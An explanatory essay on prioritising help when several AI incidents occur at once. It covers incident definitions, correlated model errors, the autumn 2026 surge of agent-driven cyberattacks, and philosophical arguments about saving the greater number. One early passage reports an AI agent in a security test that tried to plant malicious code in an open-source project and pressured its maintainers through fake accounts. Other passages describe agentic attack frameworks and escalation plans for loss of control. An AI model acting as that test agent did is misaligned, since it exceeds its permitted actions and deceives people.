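# Triage of simultaneous AI incidents: whom to help first when responders cannot help everyone

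## AI incidents, response capacity and triage

Triage is the sorting of cases by priority when there is not enough help for all of them in time. The term is familiar from emergency medicine, but the problem arises in any disaster that exceeds responders' capacity, and it can arise with artificial intelligence. Hospitals, banks and many private users now rely on AI systems, some of which act for long stretches without a person watching. If several of these systems cause harm in the same period, responders may have to leave some victims without help. Deciding whom to help is partly a technical problem and partly an old question in moral philosophy and law.

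### What counts as an AI incident

An AI incident is an event in which the operation, failure or misuse of an AI system causes harm or is about to. Published definitions disagree about whether to include events that have not yet caused harm. In *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, a paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), Perset and Aranda (2024) limit "incident" to events that have already led to harm to health, the running of critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. They call an event that could plausibly lead to such harm a "hazard". The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, also includes near harm, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026). The wider definition suits triage better, because responders can prevent little of the harm if they wait until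 it has happened.

Nobody knows how many such events occur. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* counted 1,460 incidents in the database, and 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the OECD's monitor, which uses language models to sort news reports. The monitor groups articles within a four-day window, so it can count an event with long press coverage several times. Many harms go unreported, so even that inflated count is probably a lower bound for most kinds of harm.

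AI systems can lead to harm in three ways. In a malfunction, the system fails at its task by fabricating information, writing flawed code or giving bad advice. In misuse, a person uses the system against somebody, though the system itself may work perfectly well. Lake (2026), in *‘The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane’*, describes a hacker who used ARTEX, agentic software for penetration testing (break-ins staged to find weaknesses), in one of the major cases of autumn 2026. A system may also act against its operator's intent. During a cyber test at the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026, an agent running on Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 could not solve its task within the rules. It tried to slip malicious code into an unrelated open-source project, then used fake accounts to press the maintainers into accepting it. They refused, and the institute reported no real-world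 harm.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts, classes the extreme form of such behaviour, "loss of control", as a malfunction. In this form, systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. Responders do better to separate adversarial behaviour from defects, because an adversary reacts to the engineers working on it and a defect does not. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) builds a response framework on this difference. For accidental loss of control, it proposes circuit breakers, which are automatic cut-offs that engineers install in advance and can reset quickly. For a system that resists, it prescribes a planned escalation from closer monitoring and isolation up to shutting down networks, data centres and, in the worst case, power. Misuse is also hard to stop, because the attacker may switch to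 another system when one is blocked and developers cannot recall a model once they have released its weights for download.

Responders will often not know which of these they face. Microsoft's *Incident response readiness for AI systems* warns that bad behaviour can come from a combination of training data, later adjustments, retrieved documents and the user's context, so an investigation may narrow the contributing factors without isolating a defect. Microsoft therefore puts containment first, which means stopping an incident from doing further harm before finding its cause or repairing its damage.

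### Response capacity

Response capacity is the skilled people, system access, legal authority and tools available to contain incidents in a given period. Responders include developers, the operators who run a system for others, private incident-response firms and public agencies, and each tends to have only some of these resources. According to *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI security in critical infrastructure, responders must consider whether an incident involves the model, its data, its prompts and outputs, the sources it retrieves from, its permissions to use tools or its authority to make decisions. They must also coordinate with the vendor and keep the service running, by hand if necessary. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) checks whether countries have emergency plans that cover AI, exercises with AI scenarios, and a record of incidents handled and reviewed.

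Much of the capacity to respond to AI incidents does not exist yet. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked leaders in industry, government and civil society which AI security work would bring the most benefit for its cost. Frameworks and playbooks for incident response ranked third, which suggests that good ones are not yet in use.

Money can quickly buy some capacity, such as computing power, software and hours from firms with spare staff. Specialists are harder to find in a surge, and Claims Journal's *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (2026) reported that overworked firms turned hacking victims away in October 2026. Responders also need data about the affected system. Developers and deployers can collect full data on their own systems, whereas public incident databases rely on news articles, according to *Incident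 Analysis for AI Agents* (2025). A willing operator can give an outside team a password within the hour, but the logs the team needs may never have been kept. Microsoft notes that standard security monitoring does not capture odd patterns in a model's outputs or unexpected behaviour after an update.

Authority to shut down or disconnect a system has to come from ownership, a contract or a statute, and is hard to negotiate during an emergency. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. They add that containment may fail if the system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects the risk.

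A team that contains an AI incident within an hour may still not be free for the next one, because the full response takes much longer. Microsoft divides the work into stages. In the first hour, responders block inputs known to cause harm, switch on filters and restrict access. Over the first day, they extend these measures to related variants. Fixing the model itself, or the classifier that screens its outputs, takes longest, at days or weeks. Responders also monitor the system after every stage, because its outputs vary and one successful test is weak evidence that a measure works.

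Somebody must then install the fix wherever the fault exists. In October 2026, researchers using AI models disclosed two flaws that had been in PHP, a programming language used by roughly 70 percent of websites, for ten years. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency at first saw no sign of attackers exploiting them. Five days later, Lake reports, it listed the flaws as under active exploitation and gave civilian federal agencies three days, until 29 October, to fix their systems.

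### Why AI incidents cluster

Responders who cope well with incidents one at a time may fail when several happen at once. AI incidents can coincide for several reasons, the most obvious being that many applications depend on the same few models. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) puts the combined share of three providers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, at 80 percent of the market for foundation models, the large general models on which other firms build their products. A flaw that one of them introduced by accident could spread quickly to every application built on its model. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), a paper on British finance, adds that individual firms can neither see this shared dependency on their own nor remove it through their own controls.

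*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) uses illustrative models rather than market data to show how faults in separate AI models average out as the number of agents grows, while a fault in a shared model hits every agent at once. In an invented example, 100 hospitals each run a dosing agent with a 1 percent chance of failing each day, and the available response teams can contain three failures a day. If the agents fail independently, the teams would leave about 22 failures uncontained over a thousand days. If all the agents share one model and fail together, the average is still one failure a day, but the teams would leave about 970 uncontained over the same period.

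That comparison assumes that teams must visit each hospital separately. If the provider can withdraw a faulty update centrally, one action may contain all 100 failures. With the PHP flaws, by contrast, the same patch worked for every affected site, but each site's operators had to apply it.

Using different models offers less protection than it would if their errors were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with the third expected if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o,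 Claude and Gemini on 568 questions were also correlated, at 0.77 on average, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

The effect of such correlation on joint failure has an exact form. Let p₁ and p₂ be the rates at which two models accept false claims, and ρ the correlation between their errors. The chance that both accept the same false claim is then

p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

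With error rates of 10 and 5 percent, two independent models would both fail on 0.5 percent of false claims. If their errors had a correlation of 0.36, they would both fail on about 2.9 percent, and at 0.26 on about 2.2 percent. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026), which uses this formula, reports that the correlation fell from 0.36 to 0.26 when models were paired with ones from different families instead of the same family. These results came from using a simple statistical probe to read the models' verdicts from their internal activations. Shared mistakes fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent of false claims, and with another kind of probe they rose slightly. Operators often use one model to check another, and if both make the same mistake, the check raises no alarm and responders may hear of the incident later.

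Correlations between pairs of models may also understate how often many models fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 5.2 percent of the problems, while the pairwise correlations predicted a little over 2 percent. The size of this gap is uncertain because the finding rests on only 17 problems. If the finding holds up, anyone who plans response capacity from pairwise correlations will prepare for too few failures on the worst days.

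All of these measurements come from giving every model the same test questions. Deployed systems receive different inputs at different times, and a shared weakness causes simultaneous incidents only if something triggers it in many places at once. There is little evidence from the field of this happening. *Widespread AI outage underway* (Walker, 2026) reported that ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all went down on the morning of 3 September 2026, but according to CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*, the providers identified no common cause, and the overlap may have been a coincidence.

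The case for expecting incidents to cluster is stronger for attacks, because the attacker supplies the common trigger. An attacker who can exploit a widespread flaw can do so against thousands of targets in the same week, and AI tools make such flaws easier to find and exploit. Incidents can also cluster without a flaw in any AI system. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* observes that the release of a more capable model can change the risks for everyone at once, because agents can do things they couldn't do before.

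### How triage differs from ordinary prioritising

Ordinary prioritising decides the order in which people get help. Some wait longer, which may harm them, but everyone is helped eventually, whereas in triage help reaches some people too late or never. Suppose one team faces two incidents that each need six hours' work, and it can prevent the harm only by finishing the first within eight hours and the second within fourteen. If the team starts with the first, it finishes them at hours six and twelve and everyone is safe, so it only has to schedule the work well. If the second deadline were ten hours instead, no order would save both, and the team would have to choose whom to help. Responders should therefore check that they really cannot help everyone before they start triage, since otherwise they may abandon someone needlessly.

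Some incidents do damage steadily rather than at a sharp deadline, so late help can still prevent some of the harm. Responders therefore need to distinguish severity, which is how bad the harm is or will be if nobody acts, from urgency, which is how much more harm each hour of delay causes. A smaller incident sometimes needs help immediately even when a more severe one can wait until morning.

Software teams also use "triage" more loosely, to mean sorting incoming reports by type and severity. Severity scales and reporting laws help with that task, but it involves no shortage of help and doesn't require leaving anyone out. Triage in the strict sense requires a shortage, but not a catastrophe. Perset and Aranda define an AI disaster as a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may test or exceed its capacity to cope. Several incidents that fall short of this definition can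 still exceed responders' capacity if they happen at the same time.

### An invented case

In a hypothetical case, three incidents reach the only available response team at once. A hospital's AI agent that sets drug doses is endangering the lives of five patients. A companion chatbot is urging one user to commit suicide. A payment agent is taking $40 from each of 500,000 people, a total of $20 million. The team can contain only one of the three in time, whichever it chooses.

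A well-prepared hospital could unplug its agent and work out the doses by hand, which would leave less to triage. In this example, though, each operator has tried to stop its system and failed, no other responder is coming, and the team has the access and authority to act in all three places. The team will succeed wherever it goes, and the harm will happen wherever it does not go. Real responders would be sure of none of this. The example does not specify the causes. The payment agent, for instance, may have a bug, may be acting for a thief, or may be pursuing a goal that its operator never approved.

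The definitions do not settle whom to help first. Perset and Aranda count an incident as serious if someone dies, but they allow that smaller incidents can add up to a serious one too. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* lists reversibility among the dimensions of harm. This lowers the priority of the payment case, since a bank can return money later, but it does not help responders choose between the five patients and the chatbot's user.

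Should the team decide whom to help first by the number of people in danger, the severity of the worst harm, an earlier promise, or a coin toss? And what does it owe the people it leaves without help? They will be worse off because of its choice, but the team has wronged them only if it has breached a duty it owed them.

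## A case from autumn 2026: responders turned victims away

In October 2026, which security workers came to call "Black October", attackers used AI agents against many organisations at once. Several incident-response firms didn't have enough responders and refused victims who asked for emergency help. The firms had to decide whom to help, and their public statements give a fair idea of how they did it. Nobody has reported that a firm had to weigh a hospital's patients against a bank's customers, as in the invented case.

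### The events of October and November

Security agencies call the tools at the centre of the surge, such as ARTEX, "agentic offensive frameworks". In these programs, a large language model directs agents that carry out parts of a cyberattack, and a person needs to supply little beyond the goal. Attackers were using such tools well before October. According to EconoTimes' *Incident Responders Report Capacity Strain; Research Tracks AI Intrusions* (2026), Google and its incident-response subsidiary Mandiant found ARTEX and two similar frameworks in cases dating from late August. The security company CrowdStrike identified four groups whose AI agents chose actions and ran commands in campaigns between May and August.

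The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote in *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert dated 30 November, that attackers are using the same methods against the same weaknesses as before, but can now work faster and reach more organisations. The FBI, quoted in Greig's *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (2026), assessed that ARTEX lets people with minimal technical skill run complex operations against several targets simultaneously. Responders therefore face more incidents and have less time for each. Greig adds that Canadian officials dealt with cases in which attackers took less than three hours to get from choosing a target to holding privileged access to its cloud systems.

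CrowdStrike said that a group it calls VAPOR PANDA used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries over 11 days, starting on 17 October. A human operator oversaw agents that worked on several targets at once. CrowdStrike confirmed further activity by the intruders at only nine of the organisations. A campaign like this may therefore produce few deep intrusions but still leave about 200 organisations needing to check whether they had one.

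While that campaign was running, researchers disclosed the two PHP flaws they had found with AI. On 21 October, governments in Europe took websites offline in response, according to a Reuters story reprinted in Claims Journal. They contained the risk without outside specialists by suspending a public service for a time. The disclosure still created a lot of work for specialists elsewhere, because customers everywhere wanted to know whether the flaws exposed them.

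On 29 October the Israeli response firm Sygnia turned victims away because it had no capacity for new business. Its chief executive, Guy Segal, told Reuters that its teams were already overworked when an Asian client reported a breach. An American firm then called about a ransom demand, a cryptocurrency company reported a breach, and European companies began to call about hacks. Segal said that Sygnia rejected as many victims that day as it had from January to June. Hackers stole $6 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance on the same day, but it is not known whether the response to that theft drew on the same pool of responders.

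NBC News reported on 9 November that executives at three other firms, Mandiant, CrowdStrike and the consultancy Kroll, said some organisations had sought emergency help and been refused. Mandiant's chief technology officer, Charles Carmakal, told NBC that demand had accelerated over the previous two months. Le Fil IA's *Submergées par les cyberattaques, les pontes de la cybersécurité refusent des clients* (2026) reports a stronger version of his remarks, in which he says that response firms decline most of the companies that approach them. AI agents wrote that summary from a French article about the NBC report, so its exact wording deserves less weight than the general point. Carmakal compared victims to a householder who calls the fire brigade, hears that it cannot come, and gets the same answer from the next station.

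The shortage continued into November. A president at Kroll said on 11 November that the top firms had limited room for new cases. *Cyberattack responders are booked up as agentic AI attacks surge* (Hogg, 2026) describes how Greg Davison spent a weekend taking calls from companies hit by AI-enabled attacks and found the response firms at capacity when he rang them. *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks* (Otto, 2026) collects warnings that Switzerland, Italy and Germany issued in late November. Switzerland had just confirmed its first attacks in which an AI agent helped with the intrusion. Italy's agency said that agents had compromised large numbers of systems within hours. On 30 November Canada's government said that it might take some public web pages and services offline while it applied patches.

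By then CISA had responded to "numerous" incidents involving the frameworks at federal agencies, at state, local, tribal and territorial governments, and at critical infrastructure operators. Its spokesperson would not tell Greig how many federal agencies the attacks had affected.

### What the firms counted

Reuters asked 16 incident response, technology and insurance firms about October and published their answers on 30 November. Most reported steep increases in breaches, many between 30 and 100 percent compared with a year earlier or with the rest of 2026. The story names 17 companies, and at least one of its figures, from the cloud security company Wiz, comes from a blog post.

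| Firm | Change in October 2026 | What it counted, and against what |
|---|---|---|
| GuidePoint Security | Five times as many | Calls from regular customers for response teams; comparison period not given |
| Sygnia | Three times as many | Cyberattacks, against October 2025 |
| Wiz | Three times as many | Requests to investigate suspected breaches; period not given |
| Cisco | More than double | Incidents, against its 2026 average |
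| Kroll | Up 72 percent | Incidents, against October 2025 |
| Arctic Wolf, eSentire, Veeam | Up about two-thirds | Incidents or critical cases, against October 2025 or a comparable period |
| LevelBlue | Up 60 percent | Incidents, against October 2025 |
| Rapid7 | Up 41 percent | Incidents, against October 2025; severe incidents level |
| Booz Allen Hamilton | Up 27 percent | Incidents, against October 2025 |
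| Sophos | Flat | Incidents, against October 2025; billable hours up 23 percent |
| Huntress | Flat | Incidents, against October 2025 |
| SentinelOne | Highest in its history | Incidents and requests; no figure given |
| Palo Alto Networks, Microsoft | Up | Attacks or incidents; no figure given |
| NTT | Up | Attacks in Japan; no figure given |

These figures cannot be averaged into one number for the surge because some firms counted incidents and others counted requests for help, which can rise much faster. A victim that is refused by four firms and accepted by a fifth is one incident, but it adds five requests and four refusals to the industry's totals. Apart from Sygnia's, the two largest increases in the table are in requests. *Security companies are turning away would-be clients* (Kobie, 2026) opens with the statement that breaches had doubled since last year, which fits only the top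 of the range that Reuters gave.

The insurance broker Marsh's clients reported 105 incidents in the last two weeks of October, compared with 48 in the last two weeks of May, according to Claims Journal's *AI Advances Coincide With Sharp Rise in Cyber Incidents, Marsh Data Shows* (2026). Clients are less likely than response firms to count one incident several times. But the comparison with May is weak because cybercrime is seasonal. A GuidePoint consultant told Sabin (2026), in *The humans burning out on AI's cyber frontlines*, that ransomware gangs had returned from a summer lull and kept the firm swamped even before Black October. Comparisons with October 2025 avoid this problem, and most also show a rise.

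Sophos and Huntress saw no increase in incidents. Rapid7 saw a 41 percent rise, but Christiaan Beek, a vice president there, called it part of a year-long climb and was wary of the story that hackers with AI were overwhelming defenders. He said low-level intrusions were spiking while the number of severe incidents had stayed level. If that pattern held across the industry, the firms were short of people mainly because of incidents in which delay might do comparatively little harm. But severe incidents may have risen elsewhere. Three other firms reported increases of around two-thirds in "incidents or critical cases", a phrase that leaves unclear how much of the rise was in serious ones.

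### More work for each incident

A rise of 30 to 100 percent only partly explains why a firm would refuse as many victims in a day as in the previous half-year. Another reason is that each case now takes more people. Troy Bettencourt, who leads incident response at Palo Alto Networks, told Sabin that investigations one consultant could once handle now need teams of five to 20. The company was pulling employees off other projects to fill those teams, and its subcontractors were also fully booked.

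The effect on capacity is easy to underestimate. In an invented example, a firm has 100 consultants and 100 cases, each of which takes one person. If a tenth of the cases come to need five people each, the firm needs 140 consultants for the same number of incidents. If the number of cases also rises by two-thirds, it needs about 233, and its original 100 can cover only about 43% of the work. Bettencourt did not say what share of cases had grown in this way.

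Sophos's figures are a small piece of real-world evidence for the same effect. Its incident count was flat while its billable hours rose by 23 percent, which suggests that each incident took roughly 23 percent more work on average, assuming the hours were for incident response. Meredith Schnur, who leads Marsh's cyber practice in the United States and Canada, also said that organisations were taking longer to contain attacks. A responder who spends longer with one victim reaches the next one later, so a shortage can worsen even if no further attacks arrive.

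Firms used to recover during quiet periods, but in 2026 those periods stopped. Lee Klarich of Palo Alto Networks told Reuters that defenders' work normally ebbs and flows but was "not really ebbing". Le Fil IA reported that Kroll's activity had been seasonal and predictable until 2026, when each month was busier than the last. Marsh said that incidents were increasing faster than firms could hire and train responders. *Agentic attacks, critical flaws fuel demand for incident response* (Jones, 2026) reported that researchers at Palo Alto Networks had concluded that security teams would have to restructure to cope with the workload.

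### How firms chose whom to help

The clearest rule in the firms' statements is that clients who had paid in advance came first. Many response firms sell retainers, contracts under which a client pays in advance for access to their teams. CrowdStrike concluded that organisations should sign one before they need it, because in a crisis resources go first to those who planned ahead. Marsh said more cautiously that retainer clients may receive priority, while organisations without a retainer may get help on a best-efforts basis, which means that a firm will try to help if it has people free but does not promise to. In November, organisations without a retainer could easily have received no help.

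Even a client with a retainer may not get help. GuidePoint had five times as many calls from its regular customers, and a firm in that position can run out of responders before it takes on anyone new. Reuters describes the first caller in Segal's account of 29 October as an existing client but does not say whether that client had a retainer or whether Sygnia took its case. Insurance offers even less protection. Many insurers keep a panel of approved response firms, but Marsh warned that these firms have not necessarily reserved capacity for the insurer's customers.

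When a victim asked for help probably mattered as well. Sygnia refused new victims because its teams were busy with earlier ones, and Segal didn't mention it dropping any client to help one in greater danger. This may be sensible, since a team that leaves a half-contained intrusion can lose the progress it has made. But it means a company hacked on 20 October could get help that a worse-off company hacked on 29 October could not, even if neither had a retainer.

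The firms have described sorting callers by contract before comparing how badly off they were. Severity may still have affected the order in which they helped retainer clients. A firm with six such clients calling at once has to rank them somehow, and it might well start with the one whose factory has stopped, but the firms have not described how they made these choices. Nor have they addressed in their statements whether having paid in advance is a good moral reason for priority.

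Sorting victims by contract is likely to leave out small organisations. *Most Small Firms Still Don't Buy Cyber Cover* (Hinton, 2026) cites an estimate by Helga Munger of the reinsurer Munich Re that fewer than one in ten small businesses in the UK and Europe buy cyber insurance. The share in the United States may be 20 to 30 percent. These figures are only a rough guide, because Munich Re sells insurance and because insurance is not the same as a retainer. Still, a firm without a policy seems unlikely to have paid a response team to stand by.

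Some of these small organisations provide essential services. *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026) quotes Louis Eichenbaum of the security company ColorTokens, who said that rural hospitals and water utilities may have only a few IT staff and nobody watching alerts at night. Harry Thomas of Frenos, another security company, described the person at such a utility who receives a warning at 2 a.m. and has to work out what to disconnect without cutting off the water. Both wanted the federal government to fund regional response teams and round-the-clock monitoring that small operators could share. These measures would give some help to organisations that have no contract, though they would not settle whom to help first.

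The contract is also with an organisation, while much of the harm from an intrusion may fall on people outside it. If hackers shut down a hospital's records, the patients have the most to lose, and they had no say in whether the hospital bought a retainer. A response firm that ranks callers by contract need not find out how many people depend on each one.

Neither CISA's alert nor the press accounts of the surge contain a different order, such as one that puts hospitals or utilities first. In the alert, CISA tells organisations to rehearse their plans and decide in advance who may carry out containment measures that they have already approved and tested. It also refers them to a directive on which security updates to install first, but the directive ranks flaws rather than victims. Around the same time, the FBI began a campaign called Countershift, which sets out six steps for organisations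 to prepare and is meant to get intrusions reported sooner to people who can respond. Zurier's account of the campaign includes no order of priority for victims either. Firms and agencies may have unpublished internal rules, but a victim deciding whom to call could not have known of them.

### Time spent on false alarms

Responders also spent time checking which threats were real. After the PHP disclosure, large numbers of customers asked the security firm Armadin to check whether their systems were exposed. Samantha Lewis, its head of threat intelligence, told Sabin that her team spent days going through hundreds of purported exploits (code meant to take advantage of the flaws), many of which did not work. The chief information security officer of Ivanti, a software company, lost sleep over the flaws even though the company had little exposure to them.

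Skipping this work would not have been safe, because the working exploits looked much like the others until someone tested them. But triage still uses up some of the responders' time that it is supposed to ration. It is hard to tell how much help victims lost as a result, because Lewis's team does threat intelligence and its members might not have been containing intrusions otherwise. The loss would be more direct at a firm that moves people from one job to the other, as Palo Alto Networks was doing.

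One team can also rule out false alarms for everybody. When Armadin establishes that an exploit fails, the result holds for every organisation that runs the software, and if the firm shares it, other teams don't need to test the exploit again. Containing an intrusion, by contrast, mainly helps the organisation that was attacked. Thomas made a related point about warnings, saying that if the FBI sees the same thing happen at three companies, the fourth should hear about it while there is still time to act. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security likewise thought that government should act as a kind of weather station for the industry. Sending a good warning to a thousand organisations takes little more work than sending it to ten, so responders may not have to choose whom to help in this way.

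### How far the evidence goes

Nobody has counted the victims whom firms refused. NBC gave no number, and Segal only compared the day's refusals with Sygnia's refusals in the first half of the year, without giving either number. The callers in his account include at least four companies besides the Asian client. Sygnia might therefore have refused five victims or fifty on 29 October. An industry total would also have to avoid double-counting victims who tried several firms.

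There is also no record of what happened to those victims, except for one. Some of the others may have found another firm, since Sophos and Huntress had no more incidents than a year before and might have had people free. Some may have contained the intrusion themselves, perhaps by taking systems offline, and some may have suffered losses that a responder could have prevented. Segal told Reuters that the exception, the American firm with the ransom demand, gave in and tried to pay, but the gang replied that it was too busy and would return when it had capacity. His account doesn't establish whether Sygnia could have saved the firm from paying.

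Without the outcomes, no one can tell whether giving retainer clients priority did any damage. That would require knowing, for each client the firms accepted and each caller they turned away, how severe the incident was, how much harm each hour of delay caused, and whether other help arrived. Ranking by contract and ranking by severity would have led to nearly the same choices if retainer clients happened to be the worst hit. But if they were mostly large companies with minor intrusions, the firms may have turned away much worse cases.

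Sources disagree about how much AI contributed to the surge. Schnur said that Marsh could attribute a significant number of its clients' incidents to AI, based on signs that attackers were using agentic tools to find vulnerabilities. EconoTimes' *Cybersecurity Response Capacity Tightens as October Incident Volumes Rise* (2026) concludes that the firms' accounts do not establish that AI caused the increase. Google's M-Trends report found human mistakes and organisational weaknesses at the root of most successful intrusions, but it covers investigations from 2025, before attackers used agentic tools on the present scale. Its finding is compatible with Marsh's, because an unpatched server can be the root of an intrusion while AI is the reason someone attacked it when they did. The dispute has limited bearing on whom to help, because a firm with no free staff has to choose between victims whatever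 caused the surge.

The evidence also calls for caution because nearly all of it comes from companies that sell incident response, insurance or security software, and reports of victims who could not get help are useful for selling retainers. The reports may still be true. Several competitors described the same shortage, some admitted to turning business away, and Sophos, Huntress and Rapid7 gave figures that weaken the sales case.

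The case also covers only one kind of AI incident. The harm came mostly from people who used AI tools against others, and the tools generally did what those people wanted. Responders had to contain the intrusions victim by victim, and no provider could end the surge by withdrawing a product. An intelligence executive at the security firm Flashpoint told Otto that the frameworks are free, but that criminals are still working out how to run them. If paid services start running the frameworks for criminals, the executive expects many more people to be able to carry out such attacks.

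An AI system that malfunctions in many places would strain a different group of people, mainly engineers at the developer and the operators. If they could not contain the failures centrally, they would have to choose whom to help, as Sygnia did, but they might have no retainers to rank callers by. The events of October don't show what they would use instead.

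## Philosophical arguments about whether the larger number should be helped first

Responders who have no contracts to rank victims by could try to save as many people as they can. In the invented case, they would go to the hospital, where five patients may die, rather than help the chatbot's one user. Most people would agree. Yet Otsuka (2006), in *Saving lives, moral theory, and the claims of individuals*, found it surprisingly difficult to justify in theory a duty to save the larger number, and philosophers have argued about this duty since the 1970s.

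The difficulty lies in aggregation, which means adding up different people's harms or claims to decide what to do. A claim is a reason to help a particular person, whom responders can wrong by ignoring it. If the claims of five patients add up to more than the claim of one user, then perhaps the claims of 500,000 people to keep $40 each do too. Anyone who accepts the first conclusion but rejects the second has to explain the difference.

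### Taurek's coin

In *Should the Numbers Count?*, Taurek (1977) imagines someone who owns a small supply of a life-saving drug. One person, David, will die without all of it, while each of five others needs only a fifth of it to survive. Taurek denies that the owner has a duty to save the five just because there are more of them.

Part of Taurek's case rests on friendship. Many people would allow the drug's owner to save David if David were a friend. But a real duty to save five lives should not give way to the owner's liking for someone else. An army doctor who owed the drug to five soldiers, for example, could not give it to a friend instead. Taurek infers that the owner had no duty to the five strangers. He also argues that if the drug were David's own, David could keep it without wronging anybody, and he sees no reason why another owner may not put David's interests first, as David would.

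His deeper argument is that losses to different people do not add up. If David were told that five deaths are worse than one, he could ask for whom they are worse. Someone who can save either five objects or one from a fire, all equally valuable, will save the five because together they are worth more to that person. But Taurek thinks a human death matters mainly because of what the person who dies loses. None of the five loses more because four others die too, so nobody suffers a loss five times as great as David's. Taurek therefore thinks an owner with no favourite should toss a coin, which gives all six people an even chance of survival. He would toss it even if the choice were between David and fifty people.

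By this reasoning, a response team should toss a coin between the hospital and the chatbot. But Taurek allows an exception that covers many real responders. In his example, a volcano erupts on an island, and a coast guard captain can reach either the many people in the north or the few in the south. The ship is public, and everyone on the island has an equal claim to its use. Before knowing where they would be, they could all have agreed that it should save as many people as possible. If six people do not know which of them will end up alone, a policy of saving the five gives each a five-in-six chance of survival, while a coin toss gives each a one-in-two chance. Each can accept the policy out of self-interest, without believing that five deaths are worse than one.

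A public agency that sends out AI responders is much like the captain. A private firm is closer to the owner of the drug, apart from whatever it owes its clients. Taurek adds that the agreement fails if people can predict which group they will be in, since islanders in the thinly populated south would know that the policy favoured the north. Users of an uncommon AI system can make a similar prediction, because its failures will usually endanger few people. They can expect to lose out whenever a more popular system fails at the same time, so if they help to pay for a shared response service, they have some reason to ask for a discount.

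### Parfit's replies

Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, answers that David's permission is only a permission to save himself. People may give their own lives priority because of what they would otherwise have to sacrifice, and a bystander who would sacrifice nothing does not have this permission. Many of us think that a person may save their own arm instead of a stranger's life. If Taurek is right, a third party who could save either without sacrificing anything may also save the first person's arm and let the stranger die. Taurek accepts this, but Parfit could think of nobody else who would. A response team is such a third party, since its members would not lose an arm or their lives whichever incident they contained.

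Parfit treats friendship in the same way. Losing someone you love would harm you greatly, and this may release you from a duty to strangers that a person with nothing to lose would still have.

Parfit argues that we can add different people's losses, starting with pains in a single life. Someone may decide that fifty minor headaches would be worse than one migraine because they involve more total suffering, even though the person never feels it all at once. If we can add pains felt at different times, Parfit sees no obstacle to adding pains felt by different people. Taurek may mean only that such totals do not matter morally. He must then believe that harm to a million people is no worse than the same harm to one, and the only other person Parfit knew of who believed this was C. S. Lewis.

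Taurek also thinks that equal concern requires equal chances, while Parfit thinks it requires equal weight: "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more." These replies show that no one has to give up counting because of Taurek's arguments. They are less persuasive to someone who already shares Taurek's idea of equality, because that person will say that a coin toss also counts each for one. But a coin toss doesn't take into account the number of people in danger. The team would toss the coin in the same way whether the hospital had one patient at risk or five, and the other four patients could object that their lives made no difference to the decision.

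### Breaking the tie

Frances Kamm and T. M. Scanlon turned this complaint into an argument for saving the larger number. Scanlon in particular wanted to avoid aggregation, because his theory, contractualism, tests a moral principle by the objections that individuals could raise to it, one at a time, and does not count objections from a group as such.

Suppose only one patient is in danger at the hospital. The patient's claim and the chatbot user's claim balance, so the team may help either. Now suppose a second patient is in danger too. If the team still treats the claims as tied, the second patient's life has no effect on the decision, although each of the other two lives counted enough to balance the other. The second patient can object to this unequal treatment as an individual. To meet the objection, the team must let the second patient's claim break the tie, so it should go to the hospital.

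Otsuka (2000), in *Scanlon and the claims of the many versus the one*, argued that this reasoning aggregates claims indirectly. The second patient's claim only ties with the chatbot user's when the team compares the two alone. It breaks the tie only when the team considers it together with the first patient's, and Scanlon set out to avoid combining claims. Thom Brooks observes that, if Otsuka is right, Scanlon has not provided the clear alternative to utilitarianism that he promised for such cases. Kamm (2005), in *Aggregation and two moral methods*, attributes the dispute partly to different views of what comparing claims in pairs means. Scanlon's argument works if the team may compare the second patient's claim with the user's while remembering that the first patient's claim is already being weighed, but it fails if the team must ignore everyone else during the comparison.

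Philosophers are still looking for an argument for helping the larger number that needs no aggregation. In *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation*, Zhang (2024) judges that Scanlon's solution fails and offers another based on individuals' claims. In *Numbers without aggregation*, Henning (2023) starts from the idea that people with something at stake have a claim to a say in the decision. A larger group might then prevail for the same reason that it wins a vote.

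Refusing to aggregate also creates a problem, however. Otsuka's *Skepticism about Saving the Greater Number* describes a doctor with three pills and four patients who have lost the use of all their limbs. One pill restores both arms to any of the first three patients, and further pills do nothing more for them. The fourth patient regains one arm with the first pill, the other arm with the second and a leg with the third. A doctor who compares individual claims in pairs will prefer to give each pill to somebody who regains two limbs over somebody who regains one, so each of the first three patients gets a pill. But the fourth patient could regain three limbs from all the pills together, which is more than any of the others could gain, so the doctor should give all three pills to the fourth. Comparing the claims to each pill then leads back to giving one to each of the first three. Responders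 with three shifts to assign could face the same cycle.

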